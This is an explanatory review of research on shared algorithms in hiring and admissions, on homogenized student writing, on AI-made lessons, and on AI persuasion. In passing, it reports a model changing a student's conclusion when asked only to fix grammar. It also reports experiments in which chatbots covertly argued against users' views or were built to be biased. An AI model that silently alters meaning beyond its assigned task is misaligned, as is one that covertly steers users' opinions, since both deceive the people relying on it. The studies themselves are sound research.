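A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms adopt it, each gets 2.236, less than the 2.241 each would get if both used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey slower. The highest total, 4.505, comes when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human evaluator, but neither firm wants to be the one using the human.

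### Why a second look helps

In the example, the algorithm improves the first hire by 0.043 but makes the second worse by 0.054. The second hire is worse because a shared ranking with the wrong candidate at the top is also less reliable further down. When the first firm passes over A, the best candidate, an independent human evaluator at the second firm picks A 73% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm picks A only 68% of the time, even though the algorithm is more accurate overall. Sharing therefore leaves A without a job slightly more often, 12.7% of the time instead of 11.6%.

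Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a committee that has two posts to fill. After hiring the first person on its list, it can hire the second or meet again the next day and make a new ranking of everyone. Under the Mallows model, it should meet again.

They prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though their combined result would be better if both used human evaluators. The result requires two conditions. A new, equally accurate ranking must be better for the second hire than reusing the first ranking, and a firm choosing second must do better when its rival is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates available.

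The proof begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm does better with its own human evaluator, whose judgment is independent. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does as well as it would with a human evaluator against a rival using the algorithm, but worse than if both used human evaluators. A very slight further improvement gives both firms a reason to adopt the algorithm, even though each would still do better if both used human evaluators.

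### How large is the loss?

The loss in the example is about 0.011, or a quarter of 1%, and it occurs only because the algorithm is just slightly better than the humans. With human evaluators at φ = 0.5, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if its φ is between about 0.450 and 0.468. If its φ is lower, the algorithm is accurate enough that sharing it beats having two human evaluators. If its φ is higher, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm prefers to keep its own evaluator. The loss is under half of 1% throughout this range.

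Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated similar results in other cases. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire was worth about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. In another case the loss was about 4%, but candidates' values were centred on zero, so the total was small and a modest loss was a larger percentage of it. They also found cases where the theorem's conditions fail. In the Plackett–Luce model, each place in a ranking is already an independent draw from the remaining candidates, so a second independent ranking adds nothing. With 15 candidates and one common type of random error, reusing the same ranking could be better than getting a new one of equal accuracy.

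Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best total any combination of choices could produce is at most twice the total at an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching alone. This limit holds for any number of firms and sources of advice. In the example above, the best total is 4.505 and the equilibrium total is 4.472, a difference of less than 1%. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.)

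They also describe a case close to the limit. One ranking always identifies the best candidate but gives no information about the others. Another reliably puts the two valuable candidates near the top but doesn't show which is better. Every firm can use either ranking, and all of them choose the one that identifies the best candidate, so the second valuable candidate usually goes unnoticed. The loss comes from firms competing for the same person. A rule against sharing would not fix it, because the best outcome is for all the firms to share the other ranking.

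The limit assumes that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, whatever the order of the rest. A ranking that systematically undervalues some people can break this assumption, and the possible loss then grows with the degree of bias. The limit also applies only when firms are free to choose how they rank candidates. If a ministry required every college to use one ranking, the colleges could not switch to independent judgement when that would serve them better.

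### Why applicants may gain

Even when employers hire slightly weaker people, the people hired may get jobs they like better, as they did in Kim and colleagues' simulated job market. Peng and Garg had predicted this with a model of a large market in which firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff. In their model, when firms share a score, everyone who finds a job gets their first choice.

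A lottery for two equally popular colleges shows the effect. Suppose each has room for a quarter of the applicants, so half will get a place. If both colleges use the same lottery number, the top half of applicants get offers from both, and all of them go to their first choice. If each college draws its own numbers, it must make offers to about 29.3% of applicants to fill its places, because some applicants turn its offer down. Only 29.3% of applicants then get their first choice, and another 20.7% get their second. Peng and Garg note that studies of real school lotteries have found the same advantage from using a single number.

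Strong applicants face a trade-off that this average doesn't show. In Peng and Garg's model, some of them are more likely to get their first choice under a shared score but also more likely to get no place at all, because one unlucky score counts everywhere. With independent scores, an applicant needs only one firm to recognise their ability, so when there are many firms, nearly all the strongest applicants find a place. Firms as a group then hire much better applicants than they would with a shared score. An applicant who mainly fears getting no place might reasonably prefer independent scores, while one who cares most about a particular college might prefer a shared one.

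The advantage to firms depends on two assumptions. Extreme scoring errors must be rare, because otherwise a high score may mean only that one firm made a large mistake. The firms' errors must also be independent, which is doubtful for firms using different language models, because those models often make the same mistakes.

Sharing can also affect groups of applicants differently. In *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski found that a group whose scores are more alike across colleges is more likely to be left without a place. Suppose that in the two-college lottery, half the applicants each have one number that both colleges use, and the other half have a separate number at each college. Each college makes offers to 38.2% of each group. But only 38.2% of the applicants with one number get a place, compared with 61.8% of those with separate numbers,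 who have two chances. An audit of either college alone would show no difference between the groups. Something similar could happen if colleges used a shared test or model for some applicants and their own assessments for others.

### When everyone interviews the same people

The results so far assume that firms can move down their lists until they fill their places. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that must all choose at the same time whom to interview. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and a shared score gives one candidate a 90% chance of passing and another an 80% chance. If both firms interview the stronger candidate, they will hire at most one person between them, whereas if they interview different people, they will hire 1.7 on average.

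A firm that expects this competition can avoid much of it. Baek and colleagues found that it may make sense to interview candidates in the top tenth and the third tenth but skip the second. When there are many firms with few interviews each, such strategies bring total hiring close to the best possible level. But a firm needs to know how many others are interviewing each candidate, and its own records may not show this. They therefore suggest that a shared hiring platform should give firms this information.

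### Learning about unfamiliar candidates

Schools and firms that share a ranking may also keep choosing familiar types of people and learn little about others. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, although they defend it against most other criticisms. Suppose a scholarship fund tries a few students from an unfamiliar kind of school, and by bad luck they do poorly. If the fund always chooses whoever looks best on past results, it may never take another student from such a school and so never discover its mistake.

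Hedden and Raghavan modelled this as a bandit problem. People take turns choosing between two options with unknown success rates, and each result reveals something only about the option chosen. In the monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. In the polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus a few initial results that everyone shares. In simulations with 1,000 choices, the combined results identified the better option more often when there were more groups. The researchers also proved that polyculture does better over a long enough period. One group may give up on the better option after a bad start while another keeps trying it. For everyone to benefit, someone still has to combine the groups' results.

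Hiring forces firms to explore to some extent, because they can't all employ the same person and some must hire lower-ranked candidates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, and firms that started with independent information still hired better people than firms that started with shared information. But they note that merging the firms' information into one ensemble produced better hires than either arrangement.

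A shared algorithm can also explore deliberately. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compared a résumé screener that picks the applicants with the best predicted performance with one that gives extra weight to applicants it has less data on. Both improved the quality of the people selected, but the diversity of those people differed. However, the firm that hires an unfamiliar applicant takes the risk, while later users of the algorithm share the benefit of the resulting information. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms would accept an algorithm that explored as much as would be best for everyone, but they point out that large platforms such as LinkedIn already do some exploring, and that users add more when they don't follow the recommendations.

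### Admissions, scholarships and tutoring

Much of this also applies to selective university admissions, where places are limited and a student can take only one. If several universities adopt the same essay-scoring model, and it is slightly more accurate than their own readers, each may admit a better class than if it alone had kept its readers. But together they may miss strong applicants. The theoretical models assume that every university wants the same students. If one wants musicians and another wants mathematicians, Peng and Garg expect a shared score to do more harm, because it would give less weight to strengths that matter to only one of them.

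Sharing a model could leave more students without a scholarship if each student can hold several, because three funds using the same ranking may all give their money to the same person. If students can accept only one, the funds are in the same position as firms with one vacancy each.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem concerns hiring, where the second firm must choose from the candidates the first leaves. In tutoring, giving one pupil a good explanation of fractions doesn't leave a worse one for the next. If a shared tutor misleads 5% of pupils and the schools' own choices would mislead 6%, then among 1,000 pupils, sharing reduces the expected number misled from 60 to 50. The mistakes may still be more correlated, with all the problems that can cause, but the theorem gives no reason to expect more mistakes.

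The argument about exploration may apply more strongly to tutoring than to hiring. Any number of tutors can use the same method of teaching fractions, so nothing forces them to try a second one. If a national tutor settles early on a method that happened to do well, teachers and researchers may learn little about better alternatives. But a provider with a million pupils could randomly assign them different explanations and compare the results much faster than a single school could. How much a shared tutor helps schools learn what works therefore depends on whether its provider runs such trials and publishes the results.

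## Do students who use the same models write and think more alike?

In 2024, Bruce Maxwell, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, kept finding the same phrases, word choices and even commas in the exams he was grading for an online master's course. His students lived in different parts of the US, and he was fairly sure they had not worked together, according to The Hechinger Report. He suspected AI was the reason.

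People who write with the same model tend to produce more similar texts, although the effect can be small and depends on how much of the writing they leave to the model. The evidence that their thinking converges is much weaker. Discussions often conflate three claims: that models produce similar outputs, that people who write with models produce similar texts, and that those people come to think alike. Each of the first two can be true without the one after it. Students may reject an idea that a model offers to all of them, and a student may submit a model's paragraph without believing it.

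Content homogenization, the loss of variety across texts or ideas, can occur even when each text is good. Unlike a wrong answer or an outage, it becomes visible only when someone compares many texts.

### How similar are the models' answers?

Maxwell mentioned the exam answers to a former student, Liwei Jiang, who decided to test the suspicion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers to each question from every model. The questions came from real conversations with chatbots and included requests for mottos, product descriptions and a metaphor about time.

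To compare answers, the researchers used software that converts a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map of meanings. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers to different questions typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question 50 times, the similarity between its answers averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, made by an American one, scored 0.81, and the two models used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of iPhone cases.

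Many answers remained similar even when the chatbots chose words more randomly. A setting called temperature controls how often a chatbot chooses less likely words. Jiang and colleagues doubled it and added min-p sampling, which keeps the text coherent by ruling out words far less likely than the top choice. Fewer answers were almost identical, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity score above 0.8.

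Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores make the answers look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains after this correction, but much less than a comparison with answers to unrelated questions suggests.

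Neither team had human answers for comparison. On the question about time, 90% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled compared time to a river. That is very little variety, but people have made this comparison since antiquity, and a class of students might do the same. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

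They also found that rewording a request can make the most common idea less frequent. When the request was simply for a metaphor, that idea accounted for 48% of the classifiable answers. The most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, reduced its share to about 35% but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. An app company could put such an instruction in its system prompt, so students would not need to know about it.

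Newer models appear to give more similar answers than older ones. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe. The average distance between answers from different companies' models (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model to each question and did not control for length, so part of the trend could reflect a more uniform format.

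### Essays written with a model's help

The best-known experiment on assisted essays suggests a modest effect. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone on some essays, with suggestions from GPT-3 on others, and with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, on the rest. Each essay's homogenization score was its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic in the same condition.

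Padmakumar and He compared lists of each essay's main points using Rouge-L, a similarity score based on the words two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The increase of about 8% with InstructGPT was statistically significant, but the increase with GPT-3 was not. The significance test assumed that the essays' scores were independent, but essays on the same topic contribute to one another's scores, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

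Each model wrote about a third of the text, so the difference cannot simply be due to heavier use of InstructGPT. The difference fits the explanation Jiang gave The Hechinger Report, that training models to give answers people approve of removes unusual ones. *Artificial Hivemind* itself leaves the cause open, and a comparison of one pair of models cannot settle it. The words the writers typed themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT's help than without it, which is evidence against any immediate effect on their own ideas.

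Stories show a similar pattern. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which Patel and colleagues summarise, evaluators rated stories as more creative and better written when the writers had access to AI-generated ideas, but those stories were also more alike. Editing can undo some of this similarity. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the AI's first drafts of short stories were on average 43% more similar to one another, by embedding measures, than the versions people submitted. The submitted versions were still more alike than stories people wrote without AI.

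*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Moon, Green and Kushlev compared 2,200 college admissions essays. They found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. GPT-4 wrote its essays without an applicant's draft, so the comparison shows what admissions officers might receive if applicants delegated the whole task. It offers little evidence about applicants who ask for comments on their own drafts.

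### How quality can rise while variety falls

Inoshita and colleagues took 1,375 student essays on two topics, car-free cities and the US Electoral College, and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one in three ways. GPT-5 then scored the originals and the rewrites. When the instruction was simply to improve the essay, average quality rose from 2.69 to 4.55 on a scale from 1 to 6. At the same time, scores for cohesion, meaning how clearly the parts of an essay connect, became much more uniform:

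| Essays grouped by original cohesion | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 2.09 | 4.07 |
| Middle third | 2.92 | 4.09 |
| Highest third | 3.49 | 4.12 |

Every group improved, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. The variance of cohesion scores fell by 78%, and by 68% to 69% with the other two instructions. A teacher may welcome this, since most students should learn to connect paragraphs clearly, but can no longer use cohesion to tell which students have learned to do so.

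Ideas can follow the same pattern. Suppose 30 students each think of a different example for an essay, and a model then suggests one that is better than 25 of theirs. If those 25 students adopt it, their essays improve, but the class has six examples instead of 30. (A second assistant might suggest another example, a possibility that *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) examines.) No student has a reason to refuse the better example, just as no school has a reason to consider the harm to others when it buys the most popular tutor.

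However, the rewritten essays differed more than the originals in how many viewpoints they considered. The variance in depth of argument fell by 47% when the instruction was just to improve the essay, but rose by 89% when the instruction was to strengthen the argument structure and include counterarguments. Teaching students to make specific requests might therefore preserve some variety.

No students used AI in the experiment, so nobody could reject a change or ask for a different one. Using GPT-5 as the grader may also have exaggerated the narrowing, because AI graders' marks sometimes vary less than human graders' marks. Two essays with the same cohesion score can argue opposite things, so the fall in variance does not show that the students' views became more alike.

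### Changes to what an essay argues

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 given access to GPT-4o-mini, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people without access. The other 27 left much of the writing to the model. Their essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral on the question. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs.

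The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 would avoid this problem but dilute the effect of heavy use. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify essays as neutral, which is another possible source of error.

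A second test avoids the problem of choice. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 university students' essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after expert feedback, and the researchers gave three models the same drafts and feedback. Measured with embeddings, the students' revisions were small and moved the essays in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, to some extent even when the models were told only to correct grammar. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students changed the frequency of every part of speech by less than about 5%.

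While correcting a student's grammar, Claude Haiku changed the student's conclusion. The student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A student who trusted the tool to fix only grammar might not check for changes in meaning.

These experiments do not establish that writing in general has become more uniform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years. The amount of phrasing that papers shared rose from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but was back at its historical level in 2026. The study covers professional researchers, who have reasons to sound distinctive, and does not separate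 those who used AI from those who did not. Its results are still a reason not to assume that a laboratory effect will appear in published work. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites evidence of the opposite trend, a loss of stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing.

### Does the effect last without the tool?

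Sourati and colleagues review research on language, perspective and reasoning, and argue that models could make all three less varied. Much of the research they cite concerns text that models wrote or helped to write. They acknowledge a lack of long-term studies of how people's memory and reasoning change.

In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media, and the participants' opinions in a later survey moved toward that side. However, the researchers had designed the assistant to be biased, and opinions can shift without converging. If everyone moves one point in the same direction, their opinions remain as far apart as before.

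A better test of convergence is to let people use a model, take it away and see whether their ideas remain more alike. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asking 460 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. For three objects, some participants got a list of ideas from GPT-4o, others got a list of strategies for finding ideas, also from GPT-4o, and a control group got no help. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone worked on a new object unaided.

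People who had received ideas showed no significant loss of variety in the final round. Among those who had received strategies, the ideas within each person's list were more alike than in the control group (p = 0.017). Kumar and colleagues also report that ideas were more alike across people in the strategies group, but they give no significance test. The strategies came from SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist older than chatbots, so a teacher who handed out the checklist on paper might have had the same effect.

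*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students for longer. Half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, and everyone worked without it on days 1, 7 and 30. The table gives the average similarity of ideas within each group on the task of finding unusual uses.

| Period | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
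| Days 2–6 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the difference disappeared as soon as the students stopped using ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rest persisted for a month, but the evidence is mixed. On day 7, the two groups did equally well on a different measure, the area their ideas covered on a map of meanings. The gap in the table doubled between day 7 and day 30, which is odd for an after-effect and may be related to the object used on day 30, a sponge. The experiment justifies a larger one, but it is too small to show that a week with ChatGPT changes how students think.

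### What a classroom study would need

Apart from surveys of opinions and of how writers felt about their essays, nearly all this evidence rests on comparisons of text. Each method can mislead in its own way:

| Method | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L | Words in the same order | It can miss the same idea in different words |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | Overall meaning, as software estimates it | Different ideas on one topic can score as similar |
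| Variance of scores | How widely essays differ on a scale | Essays with equal scores can make different arguments |
| Labels for ideas | Whether texts express the same idea | Results depend on who or what assigns the labels |

The samples are also too small, or of the wrong kind, to show what happens in schools. Most participants were hired writers or online volunteers, and none of these experiments compared whole classes. Similarity is a property of a group, so counting each pair of students as a separate observation makes a sample look larger than it is. A class of 30 contains 435 pairs, but each student appears in 29 of them, so one unusual student affects all 29. Classmates also share a teacher, a textbook and discussions, which can make their essays similar even without AI.

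Researchers would therefore need to assign many classes at random to work with or without a model. Suppose they want to detect an increase of 0.0124 in the homogenization score, as Padmakumar and He found with InstructGPT, and the scores of classes under the same policy have a standard deviation of 0.02. The second figure is invented, since nobody seems to have published a real one. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the calculation is:

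classes per group ≈ 15.7 × (0.02 / 0.0124)² ≈ 41

That makes 82 classes, compared with 48 in the whole Gemini trial in Sierra Leone. To learn about thinking as well as writing, the researchers would also have to test the students without AI weeks later, ideally by having them explain their reasoning aloud. Maxwell no longer relies on online exams and already asks students to teach a concept to their classmates or make a video tutorial about it.

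## Do AI-made lessons narrow the tasks and viewpoints students meet?

Mathematics problems and essay comments written by AI models call for a narrower range of student work than those written by people. Models also tend to lean in similar directions on political and cultural questions unless instructed otherwise. It is much less clear whether those leanings change what students believe. Chatbots instructed to persuade openly can shift adults' opinions, but the evidence on chatbots without such instructions is mixed.

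Many students may already be using AI-made lesson materials. Education Week (2025) reports that 38% of teachers in a US survey were using AI to plan lessons in autumn 2024. Even a student who writes every essay without AI may spend a lesson on a task that came from a model.

### Comparing AI-made tasks with human ones

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared models with people at writing mathematics problems and commenting on student essays. The human work was 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, an open American curriculum, and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on 448 essays. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They wrote each problem from a summary of what the unit was meant to teach, and their comments from the assignment and the student's essay.

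The researchers first measured how similar the texts were. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences pairs of texts share, and embedding similarity, also used in the *Artificial Hivemind* study, compares their overall meaning. Higher scores on both mean less variety. The table gives scores for the human authors and two of the models. "Asked for variety" means the prompt requested 20 possible answers, each with an estimate of how likely the model was to give it.

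| Author | Problems: wording | Problems: meaning | Comments: wording | Comments: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, asked for variety | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked for variety | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

With an ordinary prompt, all six models produced less varied texts than the human authors on both tasks. On average across the two, the models' similarity scores were 78% higher for wording and 51% higher for meaning. Changing a name or a number can make two problems look more different than they are, so the researchers also compared the texts with placeholders in place of such details. The gap remained, and it grew for the meaning of essay comments.

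Tan and colleagues also sorted the texts by the kind of work they required of students, which neither score measures. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned the labels, and the researchers agreed with 88% to 96% of them in samples they checked by hand. A comment could have several labels, but each mathematics problem had only one.

| What the text does | Human authors | Models, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem asks for a calculation | 49% | 81% |
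| Comment asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Comment asks for more detail or explanation | 18% | 28% |
| Comment supplies the correction itself | 25% | 56% |
| Comment tells the student what to do | 47% | 73% |

A mechanical fix is one that needs no judgement, such as correcting a spelling or starting a new paragraph. The models less often asked students to connect ideas across an essay, explain why a point mattered or judge whether their own argument worked. The percentages pool the models' results, so an individual model may do better or worse.

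About 96% of the models' mathematics problems required a calculation or a routine representation, such as a graph or an equation. Fewer than 1% required students to examine someone's reasoning, for example by explaining why 4(x + 3) = 4x + 3 is wrong, and fewer than 1% required them to connect two representations, such as an equation and its graph. Students can reach right answers by faulty methods, so a problem set made up almost entirely of calculations could hide their misconceptions from their teacher.

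### Why asking for variety mostly changed the wording

Tan and colleagues tried two prompts meant to increase variety, one asking for 20 answers with probabilities and the other for 20 answers that reflected different values in teaching. Both prompts made GPT-5.2's and Gemini's texts less alike. Measured by embedding similarity, Gemini's mathematics problems became about as varied as the human ones.

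The mix of tasks changed less. Calculations fell from 81% to 64% of the models' problems, which closed about half the gap with the human-written problems. But problems that required students to analyse reasoning, connect representations or invent something of their own remained about as rare as before.

A model can make a problem look new without changing the work it requires. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" and "A taxi charges $5 plus $3 a mile, so how far can you go for $20?" share few words but lead to the same equation. In mathematics, between a quarter and a half of GPT-5.2's and Gemini's improvement in wording disappeared when the researchers hid names and numbers.

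Neither prompt named the missing kinds of task. A teacher who asks for a worked solution containing a mistake would probably get one, just as Inoshita and colleagues got more varied arguments by asking for counterarguments. Tan and colleagues did not test requests for specific kinds of task. If such requests work, how varied a class's tasks are will depend on whether the teacher knows what to ask for.

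The researchers also trained two small open models on some of the human material. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, and direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour one answer over another, here always the human one. After either kind of training, calculations and routine representations still made up 96% of the models' mathematics problems.

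Fine-tuning had more effect on the essay comments, but it made questions too common. They appeared in 41.5% of the fine-tuned models' comments, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments used in training. Many were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", and only about three-quarters of the comments were accurate or relevant to the essay. Preference training failed because the teachers' comments differed so obviously in style from the models' that a model could learn to tell them apart without learning anything about teaching.

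Tan and colleagues suggest that a model learns from examples how teachers express themselves but not how they decide what a student needs. This is plausible, though both trained models were small, and a larger one might learn more from the same examples.

### How good is the human baseline?

The mathematics comparison uses only one curriculum, which the researchers describe as high-quality. A textbook with more routine exercises might look much more like the models' output. But Tan and colleagues left out problems that needed images or tables. This probably removed some of the less routine tasks, so the full curriculum may be more varied than their sample.

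The models' task was also harder in some ways. The curriculum's writers could plan a whole set of problems, while a model given an ordinary prompt wrote one problem from a summary. The prompt asked for a "practice problem", a phrase that may itself suggest calculation.

The baseline for essay comments combines the habits of 61 teachers, but a student usually has one English teacher at a time. That teacher may be as repetitive as a model, and the study does not compare models with individual teachers. As with grading, the difference would become clearer over several years, as the student changes teachers but keeps the same model.

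Tan and colleagues acknowledge that teachers' range is limited too. Nearly half of the teachers' comments asked for mechanical fixes, so the models exaggerated a habit that teachers already had. The researchers also did not measure learning. Students need practice in calculation, and they may benefit from spelling corrections.

Individual items can be good even when the set is narrow. Every GPT-5.2 comment passed the study's checks for accuracy and relevance, compared with about 88% of the teachers' comments, although the AI judges sometimes penalised teachers for legitimate comments of a kind that models seldom write. In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten teacher educators rated AI-made social studies lesson plans above plans by trainee teachers. In *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), teachers who used an AI lesson planner rated 85% of its plans "very good", but the plans kept repeating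 treasure hunts and matching exercises.

### Which viewpoints do models express by default?

A lesson on taxes or colonial history also gives students a viewpoint, if only through what it leaves out. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American voters, legislators and judges. For the comparison with voters, they asked the models to answer 46 policy questions as if they were US voters. Every model they placed on the resulting scale fell on the Democratic side. Rewording the questions or dropping the role-play changed the answers only moderately.

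The models disagreed on some issues, but most took positions to the left of the average strong Democrat on healthcare and climate. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The models looked more moderate when compared with members of Congress. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it implies a neutral point that nobody has defined. An answer can also match one party's position because the evidence supports it.

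Much of the shared political lean seems to come from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues tested three model families before and after this stage. The base models were mostly near the political centre, and all three families moved left to near the average strong Democrat. Three families are a small sample, but the result fits the earlier evidence that post-training makes models from different companies more alike.

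The lean was weaker in ordinary conversation. The researchers gave five newer models 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A panel of AI judges rated 64% to 80% of each model's answers as neutral. The rest were more often liberal than conservative, by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 24 points for Mistral Large 3. Grok's average lean was small, but it gave strong answers in both directions. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

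A model's cultural defaults are harder to measure. Sourati and colleagues review several studies in which models reflected mainly Western assumptions. Asking a model to answer as a member of another group can help, but it often produces only the group's average opinion, and sometimes an outsider's stereotype of the group.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops in Hawaiʻi where educators found that AI tools presented history from a Western perspective and glossed over harm to Hawaiian communities. One participant said that "we know certain things happened but AI said it hadn't". Image tools showed classrooms full of Polynesian children, although Hawaiʻi's population is much more mixed.

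In *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025), teachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the US found that getting local culture into an activity took a lot of careful prompting. A teacher in Taiwan whose class was one-third Indigenous thought models had been trained on too little material about Indigenous culture to learn it. These are the impressions of small groups and do not show how often the problem occurs.

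Better instructions can solve part of this problem. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), reviewers judged lesson plans that an AI had produced to suit local cultures. They rated the plans highly for local relevance and found few open stereotypes. But they also found that the plans relied on standard templates, especially in science and mathematics, and treated historical injustices superficially.

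### Do opinionated assistants change people's minds?

AI can be very persuasive when its task is to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured people's agreement with a UK policy proposal before and after they discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity.

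Much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate change remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o.

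Covert persuasion in everyday use had far less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

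Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is less reassuring for schools, because a teacher can have a whole class spend an hour discussing economic policy with a chatbot, which adults may rarely do on their own.

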